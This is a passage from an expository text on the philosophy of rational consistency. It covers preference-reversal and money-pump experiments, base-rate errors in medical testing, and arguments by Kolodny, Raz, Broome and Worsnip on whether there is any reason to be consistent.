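Participants changed their answers after arbitrage had cost them money, so the experiments show that inconsistency can do harm, even if people soon learn to avoid it. The experiments also give some support to the money-pump argument, since people who saw what their answers cost them mostly did not defend those answers. Some may have changed their minds about the bets, while others may only have learned to name a lower price for the long shot.

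People seem to learn less reliably when nobody exploits them. In some auctions without arbitrage, reversals became much rarer over five rounds. In another experiment, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet. Graham Loomes and colleagues had people choose between such bets six times for real money and found no decline. Many everyday choices are more like these experiments than like arbitrage, because people rarely find out what they would have gained by choosing consistently.

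Inconsistency can also do harm when there is no trader to exploit it. If a transport agency values all lives equally but spends far more to save a life in one program than in another, it could save more people with the same budget. A search for money pumps would not find this loss, because the agency is not losing money to anyone.

Gigerenzer, who co-wrote the review, returned to its findings in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), which argues against the view that governments should steer people's choices because their biases are harmful and hard to correct. He says that researchers have found little or no evidence linking violations of logical rules to lower income, poorer health or less happiness, but acknowledges that this does not show the violations are harmless. That qualification is important because 1,032 of the 1,036 articles on preference reversals did not test for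 losses.

Some evidence does link consistency with better outcomes. In the Pittsburgh study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, better performance on a set of decision tasks predicted fewer bad outcomes, and some of those tasks tested consistency. The set also tested other skills, so the study can't show how much consistency contributed.

In *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, Polonioli (2015) agrees with Gigerenzer's school that we should judge thinking by whether it serves people's goals, not by whether it follows formal rules. But Polonioli thinks the school is too optimistic about how well people do by that standard, and cites research on how they overestimate themselves, misjudge what will make them happy and fail to detect lies. Not all of these failures involve inconsistency, since people's beliefs about what will make them happy can be consistent and still wrong.

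Medical tests provide a clearer example of how inconsistency can cause errors. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people have a disease, and a test detects 9 of them but also gives a false alarm for 9 of the 90 healthy people. Of the 18 people who test positive, 9 are ill, so someone with a positive result has a 50 percent chance of having the disease. A doctor who accepts these figures but combines them wrongly, and tells a patient who tested positive that the chance is 90 percent, has inconsistent beliefs, and the patient may make a bad decision as a result.

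Gigerenzer reports that people can learn to avoid this error. In one study, 21 percent of 160 gynecologists correctly worked out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram from information given as probabilities. After training in how to turn probabilities into numbers of people, 87 percent did. College students who took a two-hour course went from 10 to 90 percent correct answers on such problems and did just as well three months later. He presents these results as evidence that biases are not stubborn. They also show that helping people become more consistent can be worthwhile.

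How much this objection matters depends on why one wants consistency. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences requires only that a loss be possible, so it holds even if few people are ever exploited. On the effectiveness view, consistency is worth what it helps people achieve, so the size of the loss matters. Someone has good reason to correct a mistake in combining probabilities before a medical decision, or a budget that wastes lives, but may have little reason to look for circular preferences among drinks.

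### Whether there is a reason to be consistent

A person can accept that inconsistency is sometimes harmful and still wonder why they should avoid it when it isn't. Niko Kolodny argued that there is no reason to be consistent as such, because the reasons for each belief or intention already determine what a person should believe or do.

In an example from *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz, 2005), a woman has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. She should make an offer if there is good reason to buy the car, and drop the plan if there isn't. She can find out which to do by thinking about the car, and doing it will make her consistent, so a further reason to be consistent seems to add nothing.

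According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny says much the same about beliefs, arguing that truth matters, not consistency. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't should look at the forecast. If they follow the evidence, the contradiction will go away.

This works less well when the reasons allow more than one answer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper can take either of two equally good cans of beans. Suppose the shopper intends to take the can on the left but does not intend to reach for it. Because the cans are equally good, nothing is wrong with intending to take the left one, or with not intending to reach for it. Only the combination seems irrational, and the reasons for and against each can don't explain why.

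A defender of Kolodny could answer that a plan to take the left can is pointless if the shopper isn't going to reach for it, so the shopper has a reason to give up the plan. This answer assumes that people know, or at least should know, what they don't intend. Jonathan Way offers a related explanation. An intention uses mental resources because a person has to track their progress and stay ready to act, and these resources are wasted if the person never intends to do what the plan requires. This waste, rather than the inconsistency itself, is the reason against the combination.

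It is also hard to say what someone with a reason to be consistent has a reason to do. In *The Property of Rationality*, Fink considers the rule that if people believe they ought to do something, rationality requires them to intend to do it. Suppose a drug slipped into someone's coffee makes them believe they ought to kill themselves. If people always have a reason to do what rationality requires, the drugged person has a reason to intend suicide, which is absurd. Broome's version avoids this by forbidding only the combination of believing one ought to do something and not intending to do it, so the drugged person can comply by giving up the belief.

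Raz does not think this solves the problem. Raz argues that if people have a reason to avoid a combination, they have a reason to do anything that would avoid it. A would-be murderer can become consistent either by giving up the murder or by buying poison. So the murderer would have a reason to buy poison just because they had decided to kill someone, and Raz thinks they have no such reason at all.

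One could question whether a reason to pursue a goal is always a reason to do whatever would achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor who has a reason to improve college policy, but can do so only by killing a colleague who blocks every change. Many people would deny that the professor has any reason to kill the colleague. Defenders of the principle, including Raz, can say that the reason exists but is so heavily outweighed that it sounds absurd to mention it. But someone could say the same about the murderer's reason to buy poison, which would somewhat weaken Raz's objection to Broome.

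Raz concludes that contradictions are not a reason to change one's mind. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one, and everyone already knows that some of their beliefs are false. For example, an old puzzle consists of three claims: one grain of sand is not a heap, adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, and a million grains are a heap. These claims can't all be true. Yet most people who learn this go on believing them, and it would be strange to stop believing that a million grains are a heap because of the puzzle.

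Raz still thinks the car buyer is irrational, but for a different reason. Her thinking is malfunctioning, as an eye can. She has what Raz calls an "executive defect", which makes her less able to achieve her ends. Other defects of this kind are endless dithering, changing one's mind every day and refusing ever to reconsider. A murderer who fails to buy the poison has the same defect, so the failure can be irrational even when nobody has a reason to correct it.

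R. Jay Wallace had explained the car buyer's mistake as a conflict among three of her beliefs: that she can buy the car, that she can buy it only if she intends to make an offer, and that she doesn't intend to make one. Raz replies that a false belief about what one can do is usually harmful because it leads people to waste effort, but the car buyer makes no effort. He says her mistake is that she does nothing to reach her goal. In *Comment on Raz*, Wallace (2005) describes the resulting view as one in which there are virtues of agency, which are habits of thought that generally help people achieve what they set out to do.

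This is close to the effectiveness view, which also judges ways of thinking by how well they generally work, not by the result of each choice. But Raz thinks a failure to function well is a flaw even if it never does any harm, because it falls short of an ideal of rational agency. Someone who cares only about effectiveness has no reason to accept that claim.

Critics object that calling an inconsistency merely a defect doesn't explain why people feel they have to respond to it. A person can learn that they have poor eyesight without feeling that they are making a mistake. But a person who notices that they intend both to buy a car and never to make an offer feels pressure to change something, and a friend would advise them to.

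Kolodny thinks the pressure to be consistent comes from people's own beliefs about their reasons. If the car buyer thinks she has good reason to buy the car, a friend who points out her inconsistency is reminding her of what she already thinks she should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case this does not explain. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes she can do it only by poisoning the office coffee. She knows she ought to give up the murder, but instead she decides to poison the coffee. She has gone against her own judgment and made things worse, yet she is now consistent in a way she wasn't before. If so, being consistent is not just doing what one believes one should.

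Alex Worsnip defends consistency as a separate kind of norm. He argues that when attitudes conflict, we have a reason to leave that combination out of consideration when deciding what to do. The car buyer should rule out planning to buy the car while never making an offer, and use her reasons for and against the car to choose among the remaining options, such as making an offer or dropping the plan. The would-be murderer should also rule out planning the murder without buying the poison. This gives them no reason to buy it, because their reasons for choosing among the remaining options all favor giving up the murder.

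Worsnip's account explains why the shopper can take either can but can't sensibly plan to take one without reaching for it, which answers Kolodny's claim that a norm of consistency would have no role. It explains less well why people should leave inconsistent combinations out of their deliberation, because Worsnip says only that deliberating this way is fitting. Anyone who doubted that there was a reason to be consistent could doubt this too.

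Southwood, in *Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality*, argues that it is a mistake to expect an independent justification for being rational. He compares the question "Why be rational?" to "Why be moral?", which the philosopher H. A. Prichard thought was mistaken. On this view, failing to find some other reason to be rational should not make us doubt that we ought to be.

But not every set of rules has this kind of authority. Broome points out that Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays. Eating meat on a Friday is therefore incorrect by its rules, but someone can still ask whether they have a reason to follow them. Daoust reports that Broome is convinced people ought to be consistent but has not found a satisfactory argument for this. Benjamin Kiesewetter is more skeptical. According to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, he thinks it is unclear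 what a requirement of rationality could be if people might have no reason to follow it.

The question is especially difficult for a moderate Humean. Kolodny can say that people who respond well to evidence will usually end up with consistent beliefs. But the Humean thinks there are no reasons for or against ultimate ends, so responding well to reasons can't make those ends consistent in the same way. Nothing about tea, coffee and water shows which of the tea drinker's three preferences is mistaken. If there is also no reason to be consistent as such, it is hard to see what is wrong with having all three.

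The effectiveness view offers a more limited answer. If all three drinks are available, the tea drinker prefers another drink to whichever one they choose, so they can't use their preferences to decide. A person who wants to choose by their own preferences has a reason to avoid that position. This reason depends on the choices they expect to face. If they will only have to choose between tea and coffee, the circle makes no difference and they don't need to fix it.

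The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a reason to have a habit is not always a reason to act on it, and that people can become consistent by changing the wrong belief or intention. The woman who decided to poison the coffee became consistent by forming a new intention when she should have given up the murder. The habit of noticing inconsistencies is useful because it prompts people to reconsider what they believe and want. Whether they then change the right thing depends on their evidence about the world and, on the Humean view, on what else they care about.
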